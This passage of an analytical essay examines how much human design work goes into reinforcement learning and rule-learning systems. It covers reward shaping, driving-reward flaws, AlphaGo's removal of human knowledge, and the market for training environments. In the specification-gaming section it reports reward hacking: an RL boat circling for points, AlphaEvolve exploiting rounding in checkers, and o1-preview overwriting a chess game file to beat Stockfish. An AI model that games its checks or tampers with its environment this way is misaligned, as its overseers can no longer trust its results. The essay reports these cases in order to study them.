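Starting from nothing can also waste computation. Trask, in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson*, accepts Sutton's view that animals don't learn by imitation, but says that imitating people saves an extraordinary amount of computation, and that doing without it would amount to running evolution again. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that an agent only has to learn from nothing once, because a digital agent can be copied and its copies can go on learning. That would work if somebody had enough computation to train the original.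 Brooks complained in 2019 that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain. Sutton and Javed's new company aims to run a trillion-parameter learner on 20 watts, which Javed admits is impossible with present technology. They are counting on computation getting cheaper and more efficient for another five to ten years.

More computation doesn't help if nobody can define success. *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* observes that Sutton chose fields where success is easy to define, since a chess game has a winner and a transcript can be checked against what somebody said. The essay responds to Ethan Mollick, a business professor who suggested that companies could train AI agents on good results alone, without first working out how their own messy procedures produce them. It argues that most organisations have great trouble defining a good result,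 and that the measures they settle on encourage people to game them.

Sutton doesn't really answer this. When Patel asked him what the reward should be for a general learner, he said it was arbitrary: winning for a chess player, nuts for a squirrel, and perhaps something extra for understanding the world better. He added that an agent learns from everything it observes, not just from reward. That may reduce how much information the reward has to provide, but someone still has to choose it, and a general method will optimize a badly chosen reward just as effectively as a good one.

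DeepSeek-AI had this problem with writing, for which it had no reliable checker. For such tasks it relied on human-made examples and a reward model trained on preferences between answers. It used that reward only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because the language model began to exploit it with longer training.

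## How much expert work goes into the design?

Sutton and Brooks disagree about how much of the credit for a successful system belongs to its designers. Part of this disagreement is factual, and one way to investigate it is to remove part of the design, retrain the system and see how much worse it does. In *Position*, Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024) did this with three simulated robots. They argue that the main obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning in robotics is the amount of manual work each new task requires.

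### Modelling a task and shaping it

In one example from Park and colleagues, a robot has to unload a dishwasher. To train it in simulation, someone first builds a virtual robot, dishwasher and set of dishes, and puts each in its place, a step they call *modelling*. But a robot rewarded only for emptying the dishwasher may never earn a reward, so the designer changes the simulation to make learning easier, perhaps by adding a reward for reaching towards a plate, or by ending the attempt when the robot drops one. This is *environment shaping*, a broader version of reward shaping that also covers what the robot observes, what its commands mean, where it starts and which goals it practises.

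Park and colleagues write the designer's problem roughly like this:

choose f to maximise J(π*; E_test), where π* is the best policy for f(E_ref)

E_ref is the simulation as modelled, and f is the set of changes the designer makes to it. J is the trained policy's score in E_test, a separate set of simulations without those changes. The separate test is necessary because the designer's changes can make the simulation less like the real task, so that a policy does well in it and still leaves plates in the machine.

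A person solves this problem by trial and error. They change the simulation, train a policy, watch it in the unshaped test, work out what went wrong and try again. A single training run takes weeks with some of the best methods. Practitioners put much less effort into the learning algorithm. In IsaacGymEnvs, a collection of simulated robot tasks, a standard algorithm called PPO works with simple networks and default settings once someone has shaped the task.

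Some of the shaping takes ingenuity. Most random starting poses for a four-legged robot on rough ground put its feet inside the ground, so engineers start it on a small flat patch and let it walk off. One team trained a separate grasping policy to produce varied starting grips for a robot hand.

### What a command to a robot hand means

A simulated motor takes a torque, or turning force. In an unshaped task, the policy's output is the torque itself:

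```
torque = action
```

The shaped version for a robot hand does more. With simpler names, it looks like this:

```
target = scale(action, lowest_angle, highest_angle)
target = alpha * target + (1 - alpha) * previous_target
target = clamp(target, lowest_angle, highest_angle)
torque = 3 * (target - angle) - 0.1 * speed
```

The policy now outputs a target angle for each joint. The code blends this target with the previous one to prevent sudden jumps, and keeps it within the joint's range. The last line is a small controller that turns the target into a torque. If a joint is at rest at 0.5 radians and its target is 0.9, the torque is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. Once the joint has reached 0.85 and is moving at 2 radians per second, the torque is 3 × 0.05 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.05, so the controller is already braking. A policy that outputs raw torques has to learn when to push and when to brake at every joint.

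Somebody had to choose three numbers in these lines (3, 0.1 and alpha), but the lines don't describe how to turn an object in the hand.

### Removing one piece at a time

Park and colleagues took the full designs for a hand that manipulates an object, a humanoid, and a four-legged robot called Anymal that follows movement commands. They replaced one piece of each design with its unshaped version, trained a new policy, and scored it in a fully unshaped environment. Higher scores are better, and Anymal's are negative, so its best scores are those closest to zero. Scores for different robots aren't comparable.

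| Training design | Hand | Humanoid | Anymal |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shaping kept | 38,777 | 7,554 | −45 |
| Sparse reward | 0 | 5,237 | −2,789 |
| Raw motor commands | 21,530 | 67 | −2,499 |
| Raw observations | 2,114 | 0 | −2,656 |
| No early stopping | 0 | 705 | −43 |
| One starting state | 0 | 5,735 | −17 |
| One goal | 141,155 | no figure | −2,516 |

Fourteen of the 17 removals lowered the score, most of them drastically. Which piece matters most depends on the robot. With a sparse reward, the hand scored zero, but the humanoid kept 69% of its score. With raw motor commands, the hand kept 56% and the humanoid kept less than 1%.

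Removing a design choice improved performance in three cases. The hand's score more than tripled when it trained on a single goal. The unshaped test also has a single goal, so training on many goals probably taught the hand skills that the test didn't reward but that might be useful elsewhere. Anymal did slightly better when it trained from one starting state, and also when early stopping was removed. That last result contradicts Park and colleagues' claim that early stopping significantly improves training in all three tasks.

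The experiment is good evidence that PPO's success on these tasks depends on choices somebody made for each robot, but it doesn't show how much each choice contributed. For the hand, removing any one of the dense reward, the early stopping or the varied starting states lowers the score by 100%, so these drops can't be read as each choice's share of the success. The designers had also tuned each piece with the others in place. If they had worked without early stopping from the beginning, they might have found a different reward that worked.

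A large drop in score doesn't necessarily mean the design took a lot of work either. The humanoid's normal commands are already torques, and the shaping only scales them. Removing the scaling lowered the score by 99%, probably because the policy's small outputs then became torques too weak to move the body. A designer can write that scaling in a minute, although discovering it was missing might take days.

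Park and colleagues also simulated a designer who improves one aspect at a time, starting with the observations, then the actions, then the reward, and can copy the finished human design for each. In all three environments, this designer could get stuck at a mediocre design that no single change improved. The designs where the search could stop differed from one another in two to four aspects, so moving between them required changing several aspects at once. The people who shaped these tasks had no finished designs to copy and presumably discarded many attempts.

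### Tuning the reward for a self-driving car

Papers on reinforcement learning seldom describe those attempts. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers from respected conferences and journals and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the other nine papers' authors for the missing details.

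All eight teams that explained how they arrived at their reward had used trial and error. They wrote a weighted sum of terms, trained an agent, watched it drive, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied. In a survey and user study, Booth and colleagues later found the same practice among reinforcement learning practitioners.

Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly used rewards for ways of driving as well as for results, such as staying near the centre of the lane, overtaking other vehicles, avoiding lane changes or steering straight. Each is a reasonable rule of thumb that fails in some situations, such as when a car should change lanes to give a pedestrian more room. Knox and colleagues studied eight of these papers closely, and none separated these hints from the true objective.

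All this tuning did not produce rewards that described good driving. Knox and colleagues compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could check gave the car that crashed a higher total reward.

They then asked how often a car would have to crash for the reward function to score parking above driving. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre, loses 20 for a crash and gets 0 for staying parked. A successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 10, and a crash halfway is worth 5 − 20 = −15. Driving and parking score the same if 60% of trips succeed, since 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0, which works out to one crash every 20 kilometres. With a reward this simple, the crash penalty in points equals the number of kilometres per crash that the designer will accept, so a designer who wants a million kilometres between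 crashes needs a penalty of a million points.

None of the nine functions required the car to drive more safely than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American. A car could have met the strictest one's standard while crashing about 2,000 times as often as Knox and colleagues roughly estimated such a driver would. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.

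Low crash penalties are practical because an agent that is still learning crashes constantly, and with a realistic penalty it may learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a better policy, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value as the agent improves. Both would probably make the reward more accurate, but they also give the designer more work.

### Rule learning and the older bottleneck

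In ILP, there are complaints about the labour but few measurements of it. In the tower-building experiment, Borys and Stepanova needed only about a third as many examples when they picked them by hand, which gives a rough idea of how much data a person's effort can replace. To judge whether the effort was worthwhile, one would also need to know how long the picking took.

The length of a language bias is a poor measure of the work that went into it. Learning even numbers needed only seven mode declarations, which anyone who already knew the answer could type quickly. Most of the expert's time goes into finding out which declarations will work, and the finished file doesn't include the failed attempts.

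Researchers had met a similar problem in the 1980s with *expert systems*, programs that gave advice by applying hundreds or thousands of if-then rules. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, tested the program on cases, and went back to the specialist with its mistakes. This was slow, partly because specialists often couldn't explain how they reached their judgements. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, called this problem the *knowledge-acquisition bottleneck*. R1, a program that worked out which components belonged in a customer's computer order, grew from fewer than 1,000 rules in 1980 to more than 3,000 by 1984, and people had to maintain them all. Many researchers hoped that programs that learned rules from examples would remove the bottleneck. These programs spared specialists from dictating rules, but someone still had to decide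 what the learner could consider, often through a similar cycle of testing and revision.

### What AI companies pay for

Companies that train language models now buy some of this work from outside suppliers, so it has a market price. For a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people from AI labs and the startups that supply them. In this market, an *environment* is a place for a model to act, such as a copy of a shopping website. A *task* is an instruction and a *grader*, usually a program or another model, that scores the result.

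| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| Supplier's contract for a quarter | often six or seven figures |

The figure for simple websites comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of them and reuses them for later models. Three hundred would cost about $6 million, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

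Estimates of total spending differ widely. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Wing's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from a venture capital firm, estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions of dollars a year across suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures could be right, since the first describes a plan and the second covers only certain suppliers, but neither is a reliable total.

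The best evidence about payments to the experts themselves comes from Mercor, a company that hires lawyers, doctors, writers and scientists to help train and test models. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, relays The Information's account of Mercor's finances. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from companies that develop AI models. It pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, which comes to roughly $410 million for those six months. But much of this pays people to judge models' answers, and the figures don't show how much went into environments and graders. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* relays an estimate, which it attributes to Forbes, that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. It notes that the estimate has no separate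 figure for environments.

Computation still costs far more overall than people's work. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. For a single task, though, the two costs can be close. Barber and Denain also cite an estimate from Mechanize, a company that builds environments, that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task. If the task itself costs $200 to $2,000, people's work would be between 8% and 45% of the combined cost.

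Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. His company sells that knowledge, and he was announcing $750 million of new investment at the time. Spending on expert knowledge is somewhat at odds with Sutton's view that good methods improve with more computation rather than more human input. Barber and Denain argue that without enough good tasks, labs risk wasting much of the computation they use for reinforcement learning.

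One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations" to stop models from cheating a grader. Designers also have to adjust the difficulty of tasks, because methods like GRPO need a mix of successes and failures. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time at the start, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. Another founder said that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

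Most of this work differs from writing a metarule or a perfect potential. A grader that checks whether a spreadsheet has the right totals doesn't specify which buttons to press, so a company can spend a lot on experts and still leave the model to find its own way of doing each task. The spending supports the complaint about expert labour much better than the complaint that designers write the solution.

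### Recording the work

Park and colleagues want benchmarks to measure the total resources needed to apply reinforcement learning to a task. They have made unshaped versions of the IsaacGymEnvs tasks, with the human designs as a baseline. Existing benchmarks are already shaped, so two algorithms can get the same score even if one would need far more shaping on a new task. On unshaped versions, researchers would have to do the shaping themselves, automate it, or invent an algorithm that needs less of it.

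To measure labour, a benchmark would also have to record the designers' hours, their training runs and the designs they abandoned. Several teams could start on an unfamiliar task, and the benchmark could report each learner's score after one, ten and a hundred hours of design work. ARC Prize already lists the cost of computation beside accuracy, and design hours could go in another column.

The most informative test would compare the trained policy with one that experts write directly in the same number of hours the designers spent on the learner. If the experts' policy did as well, learning would have saved no work on that task. If it did much worse, the designers could fairly say they had not programmed the solution, however long they spent on the reward. The comparison should cover several tasks, because a controller or a copy of a website that took a month to build may take an hour to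 reuse.

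## Do hand-set biases exclude good solutions?

The solutions a design rules out are harder to count than the hours a designer spends on it. In rule learning, though, one can sometimes tell directly from the bias which solutions it excludes.

### Two definitions of "even"

The earlier program for even numbers goes up in steps of two. Another correct program alternates between even and odd:

```
even(X) :- zero(X).
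even(X) :- odd(Y), succ(Y,X).
odd(X) :- even(Y), succ(Y,X).
```

Zero is even, the number after an odd number is even, and the number after an even number is odd. These definitions of even and odd refer to each other, which logicians call *mutual recursion*.

The metarule for recursion that Metagol needed for the steps-of-two program was `P(A) :- Q(B,A), P(B)`. The letter P appears on both sides, so a rule for `even` that refers to another number has to call `even` again and can't call `odd`. Mutual recursion needs a third letter:

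```
P(A) :- Q(B,A), R(B).
```

This version allows both programs, because P and R can stand for the same predicate.

With the original three metarules, the designer loses one program for "even" but not the concept, since a program that moves in steps of two gives the right answer for every number. If the designer also left out the metarule that defines the helper, the learner could use `zero` and `succ` to define "is zero" and "is any number", but nothing in between, such as "even". With the looser recursive metarule, it could still define "even" in terms of "odd".

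Evans and Grefenstette gave ∂ILP both versions of the task, with the same background knowledge and target but different templates. One template required a helper about a single number, and the other required a helper relating two numbers. In effect, each template ruled out the other program. ∂ILP found the mutual-recursion program in all 200 runs with the first template and the steps-of-two program in 48.5% of 200 runs with the second. Three variants of ∂ILP that used different formulas to combine truth values did worse on both versions, but each still found the mutual-recursion program more often (44% to 28%, 52% to 6%, and 34% to 20.5%).

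So ∂ILP learned the program that the metarule excludes more easily than the steps-of-two program. The helper for steps of two relates pairs of numbers, which probably gives the system more wrong definitions to get stuck on. A designer who had thought only of steps of two would have seen about half the runs fail and might have blamed the learning algorithm. Metagol also solved both tasks, but the steps-of-two program is a correct answer to either, so Metagol's success doesn't show which program it found.

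A learner can also miss a solution that its bias permits. Metagol failed on three of Evans and Grefenstette's 20 tasks because a recursive metarule combined with a cycle in the data made the search loop until the 24-hour limit.

In other tasks, the loss is harder to notice. *Efficient lifting of symmetry breaking constraints for complex combinatorial problems* (Tarzariol, Gebser and colleagues, 2022) uses ILP to learn constraints that let a solver skip duplicate solutions. One of its problems assigns sensors and security zones to control units. The smallest instance has 145,368 solutions, and 98.9% of them are copies of others, for example with the units renamed. If the language bias is too strong, the learner returns constraints that work but could have been better, and the only symptom may be a slower solver.

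### Taking the human games out of AlphaGo

DeepMind's Go programs come close to a natural experiment, because the company removed human knowledge from them in stages. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 had first learned to predict the moves of human experts. It also received hand-designed features of each position and evaluated positions partly by *rollouts*, fast simulated games played to the end. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, used none of these. It started with random moves and learned by playing against itself.

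| Program | Built-in knowledge beyond the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games, features, rollouts | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games, features, rollouts | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Zero, smaller network | Symmetries of the board | After 3 days, beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | Symmetries of the board | After 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
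| AlphaZero | None specific to Go | After 13 days, won 61% of games against AlphaGo Zero |

In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) attributed the program's improvement to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge". Its 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence for this, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested two changes to the network separately, and each added about 600 Elo points (a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games). If the two gains add up, they account for most of the 1,446 points between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero.

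The match against AlphaGo Master is a better test, because Master used the same kind of network and learning method as AlphaGo Zero. Master still lost 89 of 100 games. But it used the human games, the features and the rollouts together, so the result doesn't show which of them weakened it, if any did.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's architecture purely to imitate human experts. It predicted professional moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.

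AlphaGo Zero came to play differently from humans. It rediscovered many of professionals' standard corner sequences, then settled on variants nobody had known. It learned about "ladders", a kind of capture that beginners study early, only late in its training. The shogi champion Yoshiharu Habu remarks in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) that AlphaZero sometimes moved its king to the centre of the board, against shogi theory. In chess, AlphaZero gave up pieces early for advantages that arrived much later.

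However, the most famous surprise, move 37 in the second game against Lee Sedol, came from AlphaGo, which had trained on human games. Starting from human games evidently doesn't limit a program to moves humans would play.

Most of the knowledge that DeepMind removed for AlphaGo Zero was a soft bias. Training on human games made some moves look better at the start, but it didn't forbid any. One real restriction was a convention that kept earlier programs from filling in their own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that protect a group of stones from capture. Filling an eye is usually a terrible move, but AlphaGo Zero could consider it, along with every other legal move.

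Andrey Kurenkov, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018) that giving a learner prior knowledge need not limit what it can learn. AlphaGo Zero needed a day and an enormous number of games to match the weakest human players, and he saw no clear reason why a program that started with human games couldn't reach the same final level. Master's loss to AlphaGo Zero is only weak evidence against his view, because Master kept its hand-made features and rollouts throughout. He also noted that Go is unusually well suited to learning without prior knowledge, because the whole position is visible, chance plays no part, and a computer can play and score games with little computation.

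### What AlphaZero still had

AlphaZero also dropped the board symmetries, since chess and shogi don't have them. Silver, Hubert and colleagues report in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* that AlphaZero trained for nine hours on chess and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, which at that time still judged positions by a hand-designed method. AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. After 12 hours of training on shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo, the leading program. The short training times are a little misleading, because 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the practice games.

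*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists the knowledge still built into AlphaZero. The program had perfect knowledge of the rules, which it used to work out where sequences of moves would lead and who had won. Its input and output matched the layout of the board. The designers used the typical number of legal moves to set how much it explored, and they counted very long games of chess and shogi as draws.

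They had also chosen the search method and a convolutional network. Convolutional networks suit Go, where the same rules apply all over the board, better than chess, where a pawn can move two squares only from its starting rank. Only the method was general. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

None of this remaining knowledge contains a strategy, and the rules can't exclude a good move because they exclude only illegal ones. AlphaZero's success is therefore good evidence that designers don't need to supply human strategy in such games. It is much weaker evidence about tasks where nobody can write down the rules.

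### Searching with smaller pieces

When a program searches for new algorithms, somebody has to decide what pieces it can build them from. Esteban Real and colleagues at Google argued in *AutoML-Zero* (2020) that using components designed by people biases the results towards human designs and may leave less room for anything new. Earlier automated searches had mostly assembled neural networks from such components, in the form of hand-designed layers.

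AutoML-Zero searched for learning algorithms built only from basic mathematical operations. Each candidate was a program with three functions, which set up the learner, made predictions and updated the learner after each example. The search copied the better programs, changed them at random and tested the results. It started with empty programs and eventually produced a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent, with refinements such as averaging the network's weights over time.

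This is weaker evidence for their argument than it may seem. The refinements were useful, but people already knew most of them, and researchers had been using the central discovery for decades. That suggests some human designs are popular because they are good, and a search that starts elsewhere will find them again. Building algorithms from small pieces also makes the search much harder. Real and colleagues report that accurate algorithms in such a space can be as rare as one in a trillion candidates.

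AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically and builds on the best ones. It found a way that people had missed to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. The saving grows with larger matrices, because one can repeatedly divide them into a 4×4 grid of blocks. For 1,024×1,024 matrices, five levels of this take 48⁵ multiplications instead of 49⁵, about 10% fewer.

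AlphaEvolve's designers specified the mathematical form of a multiplication method, wrote a starting program and its scoring function, and marked which parts of the program could change. Its language models had also learned from huge amounts of human code. AlphaEvolve therefore made its discovery with far more human knowledge than AlphaZero had. That knowledge did no harm here because the form the designers had fixed still included the better method.

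### Solutions nobody wanted

An open search also finds solutions that the designer would have excluded if they had thought of them. In 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and OpenAI used these points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, hitting them repeatedly, while it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% higher on average than human players.

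*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not intend. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, has kept a public list of such cases since 2018. One entry is a program that learned to play *Tetris* and avoided losing by pausing the game indefinitely just before it would have lost.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues, collects similar stories from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One system was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program and was tested on whether the items in the output were in order. The evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no items out of order. In a tournament of noughts and crosses on an unlimited board, one evolved player made moves extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to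 represent the huge board, crashed and forfeited.

Language models can also reach a goal in ways its designers didn't intend. In 2025, Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research gave several models access to a computer's command line and told them to beat the chess engine Stockfish. In some games, OpenAI's o1-preview replaced the position stored in the game file with one in which Stockfish was losing.

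AlphaZero could not have done this. Its designers set the probability of every illegal move to zero, so it could change the board only by making legal moves. This hand-set restriction excluded only solutions that nobody wanted.

Designers often restrict a search in order to exclude certain solutions. The code for the robot hand kept each target angle within the joint's range, which rules out any policy that would bend a joint too far. Some of those policies might turn an object faster in simulation, but an engineer would give them up because they could damage a real hand. The engineer may also prefer a slower policy that moves in familiar ways because it is easier to check. A restriction can therefore be worthwhile even if it excludes the highest-scoring solution.

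### Telling a good surprise from a bad one

Move 37 and the circling boat both scored well in ways people had not expected. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win at Go, but points in *CoastRunners* were only a stand-in for finishing the race. A loose bias helps when the evaluation distinguishes real solutions from exploits. Otherwise, it gives the learner more ways to exploit the evaluation's mistakes.

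AlphaEvolve has produced both kinds of surprise. The matrix result was safe to accept because one can check exactly whether a set of multiplications gives the right product. Later in 2025, the mathematician Terence Tao and three colleagues used the system on dozens of problems and found that it was very good at exploiting flaws in their checking code. In one problem, it had to place points so that certain distances between them were equal. The checker allowed for tiny rounding errors, so AlphaEvolve put many points in almost the same place, where the distances were too small to tell apart. Tao recommended stricter checks, such as exact arithmetic. Such checks don't restrict what the search can try, so they don't risk excluding good solutions.

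Such a repair isn't always possible. Most of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues checked gave a higher score to a car that crashed halfway through its trip than to one that stayed parked, and nobody has an exact test for good driving. With a reward like that, I would rather the designer limit the car to cautious manoeuvres, even if that rules out some better way of driving. The argument for an open search is much stronger in mathematics, board games and small programs, where a designer with a reliable check needs a tight bias mainly to save computation.

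### Measuring what a bias loses

For the smallest tasks, we can count the correct solutions that a bias excludes. On the row of four points, three of ∂ILP's 464 programs define the transitive closure correctly. The two metarules allow the program that chains a link to a path and the one that chains a path to a path, but not the one that chains a path to a link. Excluding that program loses no correct answers, because all three programs always give the same results. An experiment should therefore measure how good the best remaining solution is, as well as how many solutions the bias excludes.

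A larger experiment could use tasks with exact checks and ask several designers to independently write a bias for each task. The same learner would run with each designer's bias and with progressively looser versions of it, using the same examples and amount of computation. If a looser version led to a better solution, the experimenters could check whether the learner could express that solution at all under the original bias. If it could, the bias had only made the solution hard to find, and a longer search might recover it. People who didn't know which bias had produced each solution would then judge whether they would use it, so that the experimenters could count unwanted solutions as well as good ones that the original bias had kept the learner from finding.

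For Go, four training runs would be enough to separate the effects of two changes that DeepMind made together. The runs would cover each combination of starting with or without human games and training with or without hand-made features, all with the same network, search and computing budget. Each run would continue until the player stopped improving. If the players that started with human games levelled off lower, Kurenkov would be wrong about Go. If they ended up level with the others, the human games would have given them a head start without limiting how well they eventually played.

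## Do tailored designs break when conditions change?

A design can include the best solution and still work only under the conditions its designer had in mind. It may fail when someone switches to another learning algorithm, the layout of the task changes, or the learner becomes more capable. The most direct evidence on algorithms and layouts comes from Booth and colleagues, who used Hungry Thirsty, the small grid world described at the start, in which an agent must quench its thirst before it can eat.

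### Four numbers for a grid world

Every reward function in these experiments consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | a | b |
| Not hungry | c | d |

The sparse reward, which copies the task metric, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. The dense reward from Singh, Lewis and Barto is [−0.05, −0.01, 1, 0.5]. Four numbers can't describe where the food is or how to reach it, so a designer can do little to tailor them.

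Booth and colleagues borrow the term *overfitting* from ordinary machine learning, where a model can fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones. They call a reward function overfitted to a learning set-up (an algorithm, its settings and a task) if some other reward function does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups. They measure performance in both cases by the task metric, the number of steps without hunger.

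They let each of the four numbers take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped functions that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196. For each function and each setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes using Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns. They then ranked the functions by the total number of hunger-free steps during training. If some reward functions were simply better than others, the rankings under different settings would agree. Kendall's tau measures the agreement, and ignoring ties it is:

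τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings give 1 and unrelated ones give about 0.

| Setting changed | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 0.07 | about 54% |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 0.04 | about 52% |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 0.12 | about 56% |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 0.11 | about 56% |

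A reward function that does better than another in one setting is barely more likely than not to do better in a different setting.

In 1,000 further trials at each setting, agents with the reward function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,300 hunger-free steps out of 400,000 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8, and about 12,600 with 0.99. One possible reason is that an agent that loses 1 point on every step has a long-run return of −1/(1 − γ), which is −5 at 0.8 and −100 at 0.99. If its table of estimates starts near zero, the estimates must change much more at 0.99 before they are useful.

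Changing the discount factor also changes what the agent is trying to maximise, so the best policy itself may differ. The learning rate, which controls how far each experience shifts an estimate, doesn't change that goal, yet varying it gave a correlation of only 0.11. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since ten runs are too few to separate thousands of similar functions, but noise doesn't explain a gap that persisted over 1,000 trials.

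Changing the algorithm had similar effects. Booth and colleagues trained agents on each of 107 human-written reward functions with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms (PPO, A2C and DDQN). The correlations between pairs of algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the plain sparse reward.

This makes it harder to compare algorithms fairly. If someone tuned a benchmark's reward while using PPO, another algorithm may perform worse because the reward doesn't suit it. The same problem affects experiments that remove one part of a system, such as Park and colleagues' tests on robots.

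### Thirty experts, one hour each

The 107 functions came from a study of how people design rewards. Booth and colleagues had already surveyed 24 experts, 92% of whom had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. They gave 30 people an hour each to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, and offered a small bonus to those who produced the ten best agents. Most participants were doctoral students, and all had used reinforcement learning in research or taken a course that covered it in depth.

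Any of the available algorithms could learn from the sparse reward, but 97% of participants shaped it anyway. Booth and colleagues checked the submitted rewards using *value iteration*, which calculates a near-optimal policy directly instead of learning it from experience. They counted a reward as valid in a given layout if its best policy did as well on the task metric as the best policy for the sparse reward. 83% of the submitted rewards were valid when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% were valid in the hardest layout, where food and water were in opposite corners.

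The main cause was that participants tended to score states one at a time. Most (83%) asked how good it was to be in each state and wrote down a number, while only 30% remarked that rewards add up over time. One participant reasoned that being fed and not thirsty was best, being both hungry and thirsty was worst, and avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and so chose the reward [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1].

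The ranking sounds reasonable until one adds up a trip. In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, food and water are nine steps apart. Suppose the agent gets to the food without becoming thirsty:

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walking to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 2.7 |
| Eating until thirst returns, on average | 10 | 8.65 |
| Walking back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −9 |
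| Total | 28 | 2.35 |

An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns 0.3 a step, or 8.4 over the same 28 steps. The trip in the table is also a lucky one, because the chance of walking nine steps without becoming thirsty is only 0.9⁹, or 39%. The best policy under this reward is to drink forever and never eat. The corridor bonus that made an agent pace back and forth had the same fault, because it rewarded an intermediate state and the agent could collect that reward indefinitely.

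Another participant's reward, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], was valid when food and water were in adjacent corners. When they were in opposite corners, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and not thirsty. Changing the distance between food and water was enough to break the design, even though the reward values, rules and goal stayed the same.

Booth and colleagues also report that 15 of 22 participants overfitted their rewards. I would put less weight on this figure, because the test made it easy to count as overfitting. It was enough for one reward that a participant had tried and rejected to clearly beat their final choice with any one of three standard algorithms. Participants tried about four rewards each, so a typical final choice faced around nine comparisons. The test also left out the participant's own algorithm and settings. In one extreme case, though, a participant dropped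 a reward that averaged 138,092 hunger-free steps with DDQN in favour of one that averaged 1,031.

All of these results come from a single toy world, which Booth and colleagues name as a limitation. The task had an exact metric, and each person had an hour. Professional designers have more time, but also more numbers they could set incorrectly.

### A robot's gait and a search that never ends

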